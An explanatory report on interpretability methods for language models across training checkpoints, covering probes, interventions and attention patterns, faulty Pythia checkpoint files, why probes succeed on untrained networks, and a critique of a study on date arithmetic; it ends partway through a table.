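# When probes can read a representation and when the model uses it: evidence from training checkpoints

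## What do probes, interventions and attention patterns each measure in a model that is still training?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them over many thousands of steps until the predictions are good. Some developers save copies of the weights along the way, called checkpoints, with step 0 as the random starting point. Researchers can use a series of checkpoints to study when the model acquired some piece of knowledge, for instance that the subject of a sentence is plural and needs "are" instead of "is".

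When a model appears to learn whether a subject is singular or plural depends on how researchers measure it. They can train a probe, a small classifier, on the network's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) and test whether the probe can tell plural subjects from singular ones. They can alter the activations and check whether the model's choice of verb changes. Or they can look at which earlier words feed into the prediction. These methods often place the same piece of knowledge at different points in training, sometimes very far apart. Much of the work comparing them over training consists of preprints from 2026.

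### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. No layer replaces the vector. Each one adds its own output to it, so that every token position has a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream:

new stream = old stream + attention output + feed-forward output

The feed-forward part works on one position at a time. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns a weight between 0 and 1 to that position and to every earlier one. The weights sum to 1, and the head uses them to mix vectors from those positions, then adds the result to the stream.

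After the last layer comes the output matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The score of a token, its logit, is the dot product of the final hidden state *h* with that token's row *w*. For the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", then, the model prefers the correct verb when this margin is above zero:

margin = *h* · *w*(are) − *h* · *w*(is)

Training changes both *h* and *w*. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, took the hidden state for this prompt from step 1,000 of Pythia-1B's training. That state favours "is" under the same checkpoint's output matrix, but "are" under the fully trained model's. A wrong answer from an early checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

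### What a probe measures

To build a probe for subject number, a researcher picks a layer and a token position, runs several hundred sentences through the network, and records the activation vector *h* for each. Every sentence gets a label, 1 for plural and 0 for singular. The usual probe is a logistic regression:

P(plural | *h*) = σ(*v* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Fitting the probe adjusts the vector *v* and the number *b* but does not change the network. The vector *v* is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction a sentence's activation lies. Researchers mostly keep probes linear because a more complex probe could compute the answer itself. A probe's capacity is how complex a rule it can fit, which is different from the number of dimensions in *h*.

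Three scores are common. Held-out accuracy is the share of correct predictions on sentences that played no part in the fitting. The split needs care: if "keys" turns up on both sides of it, the probe can simply memorise that "keys" is plural, and a high score then says little about number in general. He and colleagues therefore put prompts that share a noun in the same fold of the data. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen plural sentence above a randomly chosen singular one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It ignores where the cut-off sits. A probe with a badly set *b* can have an AUROC of 1 and an accuracy of 50%. For properties that are quantities, such as the number of words since the subject, researchers use R²:

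R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the mean. On held-out data, R² can be negative.

Each of these scores needs a baseline to be meaningful. A property counts as *decodable* when a probe predicts it on held-out examples better than a stated baseline, the least demanding of which is a coin flip. He et al. use several stronger baselines. They fit the same kind of probe to the network at step 0, when its weights are still random. They also fit one to the prompt's tokens alone, to check whether surface features suffice, and one to random numbers, to check whether the classifier will fit anything. With shuffled labels, their probes stay below 56%. The step-0 control is essential for questions about training, because probes sometimes do well on untrained networks.

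Even a probe that beats every baseline shows only that the information is present. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that probing studies between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in activations. They add that researchers still have to be careful about what they infer from its presence.

### What interventions measure

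Changing "keys" to "key" in the prompt changes the correct verb from "are" to "is", and in a competent model the margin between the two verbs changes too. Any component that carries part of this effect through the network is a mediator. In causal mediation analysis, researchers look for mediators by changing one component while leaving the input unchanged.

Suppose the margin is +3 for "The keys to the cabinet" and −3 for "The key to the cabinet", a total effect of 6. *Activation patching* copies the output of a single attention head from the "key" run into the "keys" run, at the same layer and position. If the margin drops from +3 to +1, the head carried 2 of the 6 units, or a third of the effect. If the margin stays at +3, swapping this head alone makes no difference. The result is easy to interpret because the two sentences differ only in the subject's number.

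An *ablation* is a cruder intervention. The researcher removes the head's output, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with its average over many sentences, and measures how far the margin falls. Suppose it falls from +3 to +0.5. The head evidently matters for this sentence, but it may have contributed something other than number, such as a signal that a verb comes next, on which the number signal then depends. Zeroing can also put the later layers in a state that never occurs in normal operation, which may account for some of the fall. Replacing the output with its average disrupts the later layers less.

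*Steering* adds something instead of removing it. The researcher takes a direction, often the probe's own *v* scaled to length 1, and adds some multiple of it to the activations:

*h* ← *h* + λ*v*

On "The key to the cabinet", steering towards plural should raise the margin for "are". Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, a preprint that tracks probes and steering side by side across checkpoints, measures the average change in the answer's score and compares it with the changes that random directions of the same length produce at the same site. The result is a z-score:

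z = (effect − mean random effect) / standard deviation of random effects

The comparison matters because any large enough intervention will have some effect. A positive result means that the later layers respond to this direction, but not necessarily that the model relies on it without the intervention. Patching natural activations gives better evidence of whether it does.

With distributed alignment search (DAS), researchers don't have to guess where to intervene. The method uses gradient descent to learn a subspace of the activations in which swapping values between the "key" run and the "keys" run changes the verb as intended. Because DAS fits this subspace to the output, researchers have to check, on new sentences and against controls, that it is a mediator the model already used rather than one created by the fitting.

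From here on, I say a model *uses* a representation when changing only that representation changes the output in the way expected from the property it encodes. In the cabinet sentence, changing the stored number to singular should make "is" more likely relative to "are". Other kinds of damage to the output don't count. Failing to get the expected effect is less informative than getting it, because the researcher may have intervened in the wrong place or in the wrong direction.

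### What an attention pattern measures

An attention pattern, or attention map, is the table of weights that a head assigns. At "cabinet", where the model has to predict the verb, a head might put 0.7 of its weight on "keys" and spread the rest over the other words. This would be a natural way for information about whether the subject is singular or plural to reach that position.

But attention weights show only where a head moves information from and to, not what that information is. The same head could be copying the topic of "keys" (locks, doors) and nothing about its number. A head that puts all its weight on "to" could still be moving the number if an earlier layer has already copied it there. Barez and colleagues mention the debate that began in 2019 over whether attention is enough to explain what a model does. A Bau Lab course page on tracking mechanisms through training also separates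 these measurements. It lists probe accuracy as a measure of how linearly readable a concept is, the effect of an ablation as a measure of a component's causal importance, and attention patterns as a measure of how information is routed.

So it would be consistent for a probe to reach 98% accuracy at the same checkpoint where steering has no effect and an attention head puts most of its weight on "keys".

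### Two meanings of "before"

Papers on this topic use "before" in two senses. The first refers to the order of layers in a single forward pass (one run of an input through the network), where layer 3 comes before layer 12. A trained model may encode that a subject is plural in its residual stream at layer 3 but turn this into a preference for "are" only at layer 12. This gap arises because layers run in sequence, and it would exist however training had gone.

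The other sense of "before" is earlier in training. For example, a probe might be able to predict the subject's number at step 1,000, while the model's choice of verb starts to depend on that number at step 16,000. From here on, "before" has this meaning.

If a researcher probes layer 3 at every checkpoint but intervenes only at layer 12, the probe and the intervention may first succeed at different checkpoints because the layers differ. This gap can be mistaken for a delay between when a probe can read a representation and when the model uses it. Xun avoids this by steering at the same site that the probe reads.

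### The public checkpoints, and what lies before step 1,000

Pretraining a large model is expensive, so most researchers work with checkpoints that someone else has released. The standard collection is EleutherAI's Pythia. Its original models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size once on the Pile, a large text collection, and once on a "deduped" version with repeated documents removed. Within each version, every size saw the data in the same order. According to the model card for *Pythia-6.9B*, EleutherAI trained the current models to fix discrepancies in the settings of an earlier set. The earlier set is still online under "v0" names.

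Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) describe Pythia's checkpoint schedule in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*. Each run has 154 checkpoints: step 0, the powers of two from 1 to 512, and every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000. One step covers 2,097,152 tokens, so by step 1,000 a model has processed about 2.1 billion tokens, or 0.7% of its training. Pythia's output matrix goes through a major reorganisation around this time, which He and colleagues date to between step 512 and about step 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. The public suite has only one checkpoint between those two points, at step 1,000.

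Pythia's public checkpoints are too far apart to answer some questions. *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, a Hugging Face model page by teys7007, describes a run that retrained the 160-million-parameter model from scratch and saved it every 50 steps through an early transition. During that transition, the model does worse than chance at predicting which of two named people a sentence calls for next. Its performance was lowest at step 2,850, which falls between the public checkpoints at steps 2,000 and 3,000.

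The other suite in regular use is OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. Researchers mostly use it to check whether a Pythia result is specific to Pythia. He et al. use 32 public checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B for this check because it differs from Pythia in architecture, tokenizer and training recipe.

Many studies use only a handful of the available checkpoints, and where they start matters a lot. Xun's grid has eight, at steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 143,000. At the first of these, the probes already reach an AUROC of at least 0.990 in all six model sizes. Xun takes this to mean that the information is available essentially as soon as training begins. It might be. But a score of 0.990 at step 1,000 fits at least three histories:

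- The random network at step 0 already gave 0.990, and training added nothing that this probe can detect.
- Step 0 gave 0.5, and the model learned the property during its first 2.1 billion tokens.
- Step 0 gave something like 0.85, because the prompt's words leak through random weights, and training supplied the rest.

Telling these apart requires data from before step 1,000. Getting it takes little extra work, because Pythia includes step 0 and ten more checkpoints up to step 512. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) uses a 20-point grid that includes all of these checkpoints and then roughly doubles the interval up to step 143,000. It also covers ten random seeds for each of the five smallest sizes, which helps separate the general effects of training from those specific to one run.

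### Duplicated weights in Pythia-2.8B

All of this assumes that the file labelled "step 1,000" holds the weights from step 1,000. For one widely used model it did not.

The fullest account is by Li (2026), in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, a post from February that set out to answer a different question and ran into the fault along the way. Li found five generations of the 2.8-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face, and the last three all contain bad files. In the current repository for the standard model, named pythia-2.8b, there are two separate faults:

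| Files in pythia-2.8b | What they contain |
|---|---|
| model.safetensors and pytorch_model.bin | The same weights at every step, nearly identical to the *final* deduped model |
| The sharded safetensors files (the model split into several parts) | The deduped model's weights from the same step |

The current deduped repository has neither fault, and nor do the two oldest generations. Li adds that EleutherAI was already fixing the files.

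The fault in the single-file weights can seriously mislead anyone studying the order of events in training. A researcher who loaded "step 0" from those files would in effect get a finished model. Probes and interventions would both succeed on it, and the researcher would naturally conclude that everything was in place before training started. The fault in the sharded files is harder to catch because they belong to another model, and their curves over training look normal.

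At least two other people found the problem. Xun cites a GitHub report of 6 March 2026 that the PyTorch files are identical from step 0 to step 6,300. This claim is narrower than Li's finding, and 6,300 is not a step on the release schedule, so the number may be a mistake. Xun also describes finding the fault independently, with an automatic check, and calls the outside reports later corroboration. Xun doesn't say when the check caught it, though, so it is unclear who found it first.

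A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. Two checkpoints from different points in training should never have identical weights, so every fingerprint in a run should be unique. Xun computes a fingerprint of each checkpoint's weights and stops if any two match. Checking that the files load or have the right size would not have helped, because a copy of the wrong checkpoint passes both tests.

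Comparing fingerprints within one run misses some faults. The sharded 2.8B files all differ from one another, so they pass, and only a comparison with the deduped repository reveals the problem. In Pythia-1B, Wang and colleagues found that the checkpoint for step 116,000 holds weights from some other training run, while those for steps 115,000 and 117,000 are almost the same as each other. The misplaced checkpoint also passes because its fingerprint is unique, but it can be detected by measuring the distance between neighbouring checkpoints.

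An intact checkpoint can also be mislabeled. Li originally asked whether EleutherAI had trained pythia-2.8b-deduped on the deduplicated Pile. Li resumed training from the model's step 0 on each version of the data, and in every setting the standard Pile brought the weights slightly closer to the published ones. In the control, the 70-million-parameter deduped model, the deduplicated data brought them closer, as expected. Li calls the evidence convincing but not conclusive. If pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on the standard Pile, the intact 2.8B repository that researchers would naturally switch to is still a sound record of training over time, but comparisons between its data and that of the other deduped models are unsound.

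## Why can a probe succeed on a network that has never been trained?

At step 0, Pythia-1.4B has random weights and has not processed any text. Yet in *When and How Long?*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) fitted a probe to its activations that predicts the day of the year with an R² of 0.956. By the usual standard for probes, this score would mean that the untrained network represents dates almost perfectly.

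Their probe is a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. For day number *D*, it predicts two quantities:

sin(2π*D*/365) and cos(2π*D*/365)

These are the coordinates of the date on a circle, so 31 December is next to 1 January. Fadnavis and his co-authors scored the probe by five-fold cross-validation, splitting the data into five parts and testing the probe on each part after fitting it to the other four. At each checkpoint they kept the layer with the best score, which at step 0 was layer 21 of a 24-layer network. Picking the best of 24 layers inflates the score slightly, but far too little to raise it from the chance level of 0 to 0.956.

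### Two more untrained networks

Probes can also succeed on untrained networks other than Pythia. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026) studied SynFlowNet, a model that designs molecules by choosing chemical reactions and purchasable ingredients one step at a time. SynFlowNet is a graph transformer that takes in a molecule as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as links, and turns it into a vector of 256 numbers. They fitted linear probes to the vectors of 32,054 molecules to predict eleven properties, including size, polarity, drug-likeness and whether the molecule contains a halogen. Then they built the same network with random weights, ran the same molecules through it and fitted the probes again.

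Probes on the untrained network scored within 0.036 of those on the trained one for every property, measured by R² for quantities and AUROC for yes/no properties. For drug-likeness, the R² was 0.586 with training and 0.581 without. For size, the untrained network did slightly better. With shuffled labels, the yes/no probes fell to an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.52, so the probes were picking up something real in both networks. The comparison uses only one random initialisation, but the gaps are so small that more would probably not change the conclusion. Training clearly did change the model, as A S and colleagues point out, since only the trained one generates good molecules, but their probes don't detect the change.

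The other case comes from research on introspection, which asks whether language models can report on their own internal states. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B a list of nine short sentences and added a vector to the residual stream at every word of one sentence. The vector was four times as long as a typical activation. In half the trials it pointed in a random direction, and in the other half it came from a concept word. The text was the same whichever sentence received the vector. They then trained a nine-way logistic regression to identify that sentence from the activation at the last token of the prompt, 24 layers further up.

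At step 0, before any training, the probe scored 37.2%, compared with 11.1% for chance (one in nine) and 11.3% with shuffled labels. After 8.4 billion tokens of training it scored 98.3%, although the model's own answers were still at chance. Rubin and colleagues chose this setting from a wider sweep based on how well the finished model answered, so the choice should not have favoured the step-0 probe. With a vector half as long, the step-0 probe still scored 30.5%.

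| Study | What the probe predicts | No information | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fadnavis and colleagues | Day of the year | R² of 0 | 0.956 | 0.998 |
| A S and colleagues | Drug-likeness of a molecule | R² of 0 | 0.581 | 0.586 |
| Rubin and colleagues | Which of nine sentences they altered | 11.1% correct | 37.2% | 99.1% |

All three are preprints. Training added almost nothing to the probe's score in the chemistry study, but it accounted for most of the final score in the introspection study. A probe can evidently work at step 0 in several different situations and for several different reasons.

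### Random layers keep most of their input

It is tempting to imagine that random weights scramble the input beyond recovery. Mostly they don't.

A language model begins by looking up a vector for each token. At step 0, these vectors are random. In a space with many dimensions, two random vectors are almost always close to perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions. For Pythia-1.4B, which has 2,048 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.022. The vectors for the twelve months therefore start out clearly different from one another.

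A linear probe can exploit this directly. Let *r*(*m*) be the random vector for month *m*, scaled to length 1, and let *y*(*m*) be whatever number the researcher wants the probe to output for that month. Then take this direction:

*v* = *y*(Jan) *r*(Jan) + *y*(Feb) *r*(Feb) + … + *y*(Dec) *r*(Dec)

The dot product of *v* with *r*(March) is *y*(March) plus eleven small errors, one for each of the other months. Ordinary least squares can remove those errors, because twelve random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are linearly independent. This works even if the network has learned nothing about months, as long as it gives them different vectors.

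Each later layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the original vector is still part of the sum at the top of the network. What the random layers add also depends on the input. Johnson and Lindenstrauss proved in 1984 that multiplying a set of points by a suitable random matrix nearly preserves the distances between them, provided the output has enough dimensions, so inputs that start far apart tend to stay apart. Training can discard distinctions that don't help with the task, which may be why a probe for molecular size did slightly better on SynFlowNet's untrained copy than on the trained model.

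Random layers can also make some properties *easier* to decode. Suppose a sentence counts as negative when it contains exactly one of two negation words. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be 1 if the corresponding word is present and 0 if it is absent. No linear rule on *x*₁ and *x*₂ gives the right label in all four cases. But add one nonlinear unit that outputs max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1), and a linear rule suffices:

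label = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2 × max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

A wide random layer has thousands of units, each computing a nonlinear function of the input with its own random weights. The probe only has to find a useful combination of them. Rahimi and Recht showed in 2007 that a linear model on enough of these random features can approximate a much more flexible type of classifier. A linear probe on a random network can therefore express rules that a linear probe on the tokens cannot, which is a good reason to include a step-0 baseline as well as the tokens-only baseline that He and colleagues used.

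### The input may already contain the answer

An untrained network that preserves its input can support a successful probe only if the label is easy to get from that input. This was true in the chemistry study, where every probed property follows from the molecule's structure by a fixed formula and standard chemistry software computes it directly. A S and colleagues also fitted their probes to simple counts and structural fingerprints from that software, without a neural network. When they split the molecules at random, probes on the trained network never beat this baseline by more than 0.036. They did worse than the baseline on four of the eleven properties, including flexibility, where the gap was 0.202.

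In text, the simplest case is a token that reveals the label and appears in both the probe's training and test sentences. For example, the probe can memorise that "keys" is plural even if the word's vector is random.

But if the researcher keeps every sentence with "keys" out of the probe's training data, the probe will perform at chance on "keys" in an untrained network, unless something else in the sentence indicates the noun's number. The network's vector for "keys" has no connection to its vectors for "dogs" or "tables", so what the probe learned about those words doesn't carry over. In a trained network, plural nouns may share a direction, which lets the probe generalise to nouns that were not in its training data. A probe's score at step 0 therefore depends heavily on how the researcher split the data, and a high score often means that the same tokens appear in both the training and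 test sets.

The introspection study is different because the text gives no clue to the label. The sentences read the same whichever one the researchers alter, so the probe has to find a trace of the added vector at a token they never touched. Training also raised the score most in this study. With only three studies, that could be a coincidence, but one would expect training to have more room to help when the raw input reveals less about the label.

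### Attention mixes tokens before it has learned where to look

Attention heads carry a trace of an altered sentence to the last token even before training, when the network's weights are random.

In a random network, the scores from which an attention head computes its weights are typically all close to zero, so the weights are nearly equal. At position 100, the head gives each of the 100 available positions a weight of about 0.01. It then averages their vectors, multiplies the result by random matrices and adds it to the residual stream. The last token's vector therefore includes a small contribution from every token before it. A probe on that vector can often identify which words the text contained, even though no head has been trained to detect them.

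Rubin and colleagues tested this more directly. They took three networks with independent random weights, removed the instructions and the question from the prompt, and read the activations at tokens after the list. They fitted and tested the probe on separate pools of sentences. With an added vector eight times the typical length, the probe found the altered sentence 31.5% of the time immediately after the list and 21.5% after another 256 tokens of text. Without an added vector, it scored 11.5% and 10.9%. The decline fits the averaging account, since each extra token dilutes the vector's effect on the average.

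An equal average over all positions would not reveal which sentence changed, so something else must distinguish the positions. The rule that tokens can only attend backwards may do this. A change to the second sentence reaches the tokens of seven later sentences, which all pass it on to the last token in the next layer, while a change to the eighth sentence reaches the tokens of only one later sentence. The architecture would then provide information about position without any training.

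In a graph transformer, each atom's vector picks up information from other atoms in a pattern set by the molecule's structure, and the network then pools all the atoms into one vector. A S and colleagues attribute their result to this architecture and the atom features the network receives as input.

### Many dimensions and few examples

Probes often have more input dimensions than training examples, so perhaps they can fit any set of labels.

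On its training data, it can. Take three points on a sheet of paper, not all on one line, and label each of them 0 or 1. There are eight ways to do this, and for every one of them a straight line separates the 0s from the 1s. With four points there are sixteen labellings, and a line can handle at most fourteen. In 1965 Thomas Cover gave the general count. For *N* points in *d* dimensions, with no special alignments among them, the number of labellings that a flat boundary through the origin can separate is:

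C(*N*, *d*) = 2 × [ (*N*−1 choose 0) + (*N*−1 choose 1) + … + (*N*−1 choose *d*−1) ]

(A boundary that doesn't have to pass through the origin adds one to *d*, so the sheet of paper has *d* = 3.) If *N* is no larger than *d*, this equals 2^*N*, the number of possible labellings. At *N* = 2*d* it is exactly half that number, and as *N* grows far beyond 2*d* the fraction approaches zero.

Rubin and colleagues fitted each probe to 288 examples in 5,120 dimensions. With so many more dimensions than examples, a linear probe can fit any training labels, including random ones. When they shuffled the labels, accuracy on held-out examples was 11.3%, or chance. This is expected, because random test labels have no connection to the training data, so even a perfect fit to that data doesn't help predict them. The probes' ability to fit any labels makes their training accuracy meaningless, but it can't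 explain why the step-0 probe got 37.2% on held-out examples.

It doesn't explain the chemistry result either. Those probes were trained on about 25,600 molecules in 256 dimensions, a hundred times as many examples as dimensions, so a linear rule could not have fitted arbitrary labels even on the training set.

Fadnavis and colleagues conclude from their step-0 score that the probe "tracks dimensional capacity, not mechanism learning". If capacity means the ability to fit anything, that alone would not produce an R² of 0.956 on held-out dates. More dimensions could still raise the score by making different tokens easier to separate. They also give the probe more room to memorise, which would help on the test set if it contains near-copies of the training examples.

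### Random encoders in sentence probing

Researchers who probed sentence encoders in the late 2010s would not have been surprised by any of this, because several groups had probed untrained encoders. The encoders were mostly LSTMs, an older type of network that processes a sentence one word at a time.

In 2018, Conneau and colleagues introduced ten probing tasks for sentence vectors, such as predicting a sentence's length, its tense or the depth of its grammatical tree. Their baselines included untrained encoders with random weights. One of these, a bidirectional LSTM that keeps the largest value of each feature across the sentence, did well on many of the tasks, which they took as a sign of how much the architecture itself contributes.

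In *Language Modeling Teaches You More than Translation Does*, published the same year, Zhang and Bowman probed LSTMs for parts of speech and more detailed grammatical tags. Random, frozen LSTMs did strikingly well, although trained language models did better. When Zhang and Bowman gave the probe less labelled data, the random networks no longer did well. They explained that with enough labelled examples, a probe can memorise which tags go with which words and their neighbours. It needs far fewer examples when the encoder has already grouped similar words together. Probing with less data is therefore an easy way to tell a learned representation from a well-preserved input, but none of the three 2026 studies uses it as a test at step 0.

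Wieting and Kiela's *No Training Required* (2019) compared random encoders, built on existing word vectors, with well-known trained encoders on practical classification tasks such as sentiment, rather than on probing tasks. The trained encoders were better, but by surprisingly little. The word vectors had already been trained on large amounts of text, so only the layers above them were random. In Pythia at step 0 the word vectors are random too, but that doesn't necessarily make its score of 0.956 more impressive than the older results.

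### How much is the name of the month worth?

The probe could score highly just by recovering which *month* a date falls in. The following calculation is this report's own, not the paper's.

Let θ be the angle of a date on the yearly circle, so that the probe's targets are sin θ and cos θ. Divide the circle into twelve equal months. Each has a half-width of *w* = π/12. If a probe can identify the month but knows nothing about the day, its best guess for sin θ is the average over that month. For a month centred on angle *c*, this is:

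average of sin θ = sin *c* × (sin *w*)/*w*

The best guess for cos θ shrinks by the same factor. Over the year, each target has a variance of 1/2, and each set of guesses has a variance of 1/2 × ((sin *w*)/*w*)². When the guesses are averages of this kind, R² is the second variance divided by the first:

R² = ((sin *w*)/*w*)² = (0.2588/0.2618)² ≈ 0.977

So a probe that knows only the month can beat the 0.956 at step 0. Real month lengths leave the result at 0.977, and estimating the monthly averages from four fifths of the days costs only about 0.001. The same formula gives the value of coarser and finer knowledge:

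| What the probe can identify | R² |
|---|---|
| Which half of the year | 0.405 |
| Which quarter | 0.811 |
| Which month | 0.977 |
| Which week | 0.999 |

A probe that always guesses the middle of the correct month is wrong by more than seven days on average. This error barely lowers R², because nearly all the variation in the targets is between months.

Knowing the day of the month as well barely helps a linear probe. If the date lies at an angle δ from the centre of its month, then:

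sin(*c* + δ) = sin *c* cos δ + cos *c* sin δ

Both terms multiply a quantity that depends on the month by one that depends on the day. A linear probe on separate month and day tokens can only add a number for the month to a number for the day. For any fixed δ, the terms cancel out over the twelve months, so the best number for the day is zero. Such a probe can therefore score at most about 0.977 until some layer combines the two tokens. Pythia scores 0.960 at step 128 and 0.983 at step 512, so passing this limit may mark a real change early in training.

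This explanation fits the cross-validation that Fadnavis and colleagues used very well. They stratified the folds by month, so every fold contains days from all twelve months. For each test date, the probe had already trained on roughly 24 other days of the same month, so for a date in March it would need only a random vector for "March".

The wording of the prompts is less certain. For another model, Gemma 2 2B, the prompts put each of 365 days into ten templates, but the paper does not print the templates. Its example questions have dates like "March 15th", and if the templates do too, a probe could read the month from the prompt. If they have phrases like "day 74 of the year" instead, the month isn't named, and the probe would have to rely on some other clue.

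They also don't state which token they probed in Pythia. In one of the Gemma analyses, they probed the last content token of the prompt. If they did the same in Pythia, attention with random weights must have carried information about the month to that token from an earlier position. The choice of layer 21 at step 0 would then make sense, since each layer gives attention another chance to move that information. Probing the month token itself would not have required such a deep layer. This is only weak evidence that they probed a later token, because the scores at different layers may have been nearly the same.

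The month explanation is therefore sufficient and plausible, but unconfirmed. Two experiments could settle it, neither of which is in the paper's step-0 results. One is to fit the same probe to the prompt's tokens without a network. If the explanation is right, the probe should score close to 0.977. The other is to hold out whole months, so that the probe must place March on the circle without having seen any March dates. In an untrained network, the vector for "March" holds no information about where March belongs, so the R² should fall to zero or below. A trained network might well place March between February and April.

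## What forms during training when a date probe already works at the start?

A date probe that scores 0.956 on Pythia's random weights has almost no room to improve, so we can't use its score to tell when the model learned anything about dates. Fadnavis and colleagues therefore looked for other changes. Their May 2026 preprint is about questions such as "How many days between March 15th and June 22nd?" (the answer is 99). It mostly covers finished models, especially Google's Gemma 2 2B, but a short supplement applies some of the same measurements to eight checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. The measurements are easier to understand in Gemma first, because Gemma can at least do the task some of the time.

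### Deleting directions from Gemma

Gemma 2 2B gets 42% of the duration questions right. Fadnavis and colleagues fitted their sine-and-cosine probe at every layer and kept the layer where it did best, which was layer 1 of 26, counting from 0. They then deleted the probe's directions from the activations. If the rows of a matrix *U* are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the directions to delete, the ablation is:

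*h* ← *h* − *U*ᵀ*Uh*

The edit leaves everything in the activation *h* outside those directions unchanged. It lowered the model's accuracy by 0.6 percentage points from 39.5%. In another evaluation, where the intact model scored 42%, the drop was one point. A gradient-descent search of the same layer, called DAS, found four directions that matter a great deal. Deleting those four lowered accuracy from 42% to 0%, while deleting four random directions lowered it by an average of 0.04 points over 25 draws.

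The same thing happened in three other models. The DAS ablation reduced accuracy from 44% to 0% in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, from 51% to 0% in Qwen 2.5 7B and from 51% to 6% in Gemma 2 9B. Gemma 2 2B also showed the pattern on single-digit addition (100% to 32%, 25 prompts) and on moves along a number line (20% to 0%, 60 prompts), though these tests were small.

Fadnavis and colleagues conclude that the probe finds the date in directions the model doesn't compute with. Deleting one probe's directions is a weak test of this, because the date could also be decodable from other directions. They also ran a better test using LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which aims to remove everything that a linear probe could use to predict a property. When they applied it to the day of the year, accuracy went up by a point.

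It also matters which tokens they edited. According to one sentence in the supplement, they ablated at the token just before the answer. If they edited only that token, the activations at "March" and "June" were intact, and attention heads in later layers could still read the dates from there. Erasing the date from the last token at layer 1 should then do no harm, whether or not the model uses the probe's directions elsewhere. Their pseudocode doesn't restrict the edit to one token, so it's unclear which version they ran.

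### A search for damage

What they call DAS isn't the swap-based search that usually has this name, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced. With dates, that search would favour a subspace if copying its contents from a run on "March 15th and July 22nd" into a run on "March 15th and June 22nd" moved the answer from 99 to 129. *Beyond the Readout* (2026), which applies DAS to arithmetic, uses a loss of this kind:

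loss = −log P(the answer that fits the swapped value)

Breaking the model doesn't lower this loss, because a broken model has no reason to give the right answer to a *different* question.

Fadnavis and colleagues' search deletes a subspace, without swapping anything, and measures the probability of the correct answer. They contradict themselves about whether the search minimises or maximises the negative log-likelihood of that answer. According to the main text and the pseudocode, it minimises it, which would find the four directions the model is best off without. According to the notation table, it maximises it. The results fit only the second version. Accuracy collapses, and they report a final "negative log-likelihood" of about −105. This quantity can't be negative, but a flipped sign would explain the value. So the DAS subspace in this study is very likely the four most damaging directions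 to remove that the search could find.

Removing all four directions raises the loss by 69, which divides the probability of the correct answer by about 10³⁰. A model that had lost all information and guessed evenly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would have a loss of ln(256,000), or about 12.5. The ablated model's loss is much higher, so it must be predicting something else with near certainty. Fadnavis and colleagues also report that none of its answers begins with an integer. I would expect a model that had lost only the dates to keep giving numbers, even if they were wrong.

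But Gemma doesn't need the subspace for numbers in general. With the same four directions deleted, it still answered all 80 addition questions and all 80 counting questions correctly, and lost 10 points on 80 subtraction questions. So the subspace does something fairly specific to these date prompts, but it's unclear what. In one part of the supplement, its directions lie closest to the vectors for January, February and March. In another, the interpretable features nearest to it respond to the word "is", which ends the prompt. The subspace could represent the date, or it could be part of how Gemma starts an answer to this kind of question.

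Random directions are also a weak control, because a random subspace contains only about 4% of an activation's length, while the DAS subspace contains about 19%. The top four principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, are a fairer control because nobody chose them for their effect on the answer. Deleting them caused a drop of 18.5 points, and deleting the DAS subspace caused a drop a little over twice as large. Fadnavis and colleagues emphasise a ratio of 1,050, which they get by dividing 42 by 0.04, but the 0.04 is smaller than its standard error of 0.19.

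Their choice of seeds is less of a worry. On Gemma 2 2B, they ran the search from five random starts and reported the run with the lowest final loss, but all five brought accuracy down to 2% or less. They ran the search once for each of the two largest models.

### Why 88 degrees is what chance predicts

The study's main measurement is the set of angles between the probe's subspace and the DAS subspace. Two *k*-dimensional subspaces have *k* angles between them, called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest one left when the vectors must be perpendicular to those already chosen from the same subspace. If the rows of *U* and *V* are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of *UV*ᵀ. The angles are all 0° when the subspaces are identical and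 all 90° when they are perpendicular.

In Gemma the average angle between probe and DAS subspace is about 88°. This sounds like a striking degree of separation until one works out what random subspaces would give. As with Pythia's random token vectors, the squared cosine between two random directions in *d* dimensions averages 1/*d*. A fixed *k*-dimensional subspace therefore captures *k*/*d* of a random vector's squared length on average. This is also the average of cos²θ for two random *k*-dimensional subspaces, which gives a typical angle of:

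θ ≈ arccos √(*k*/*d*)

Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions:

| Dimensions in each subspace | √(*k*/*d*) | Chance angle | Measured angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.029 | 88.3° | 88.3° |
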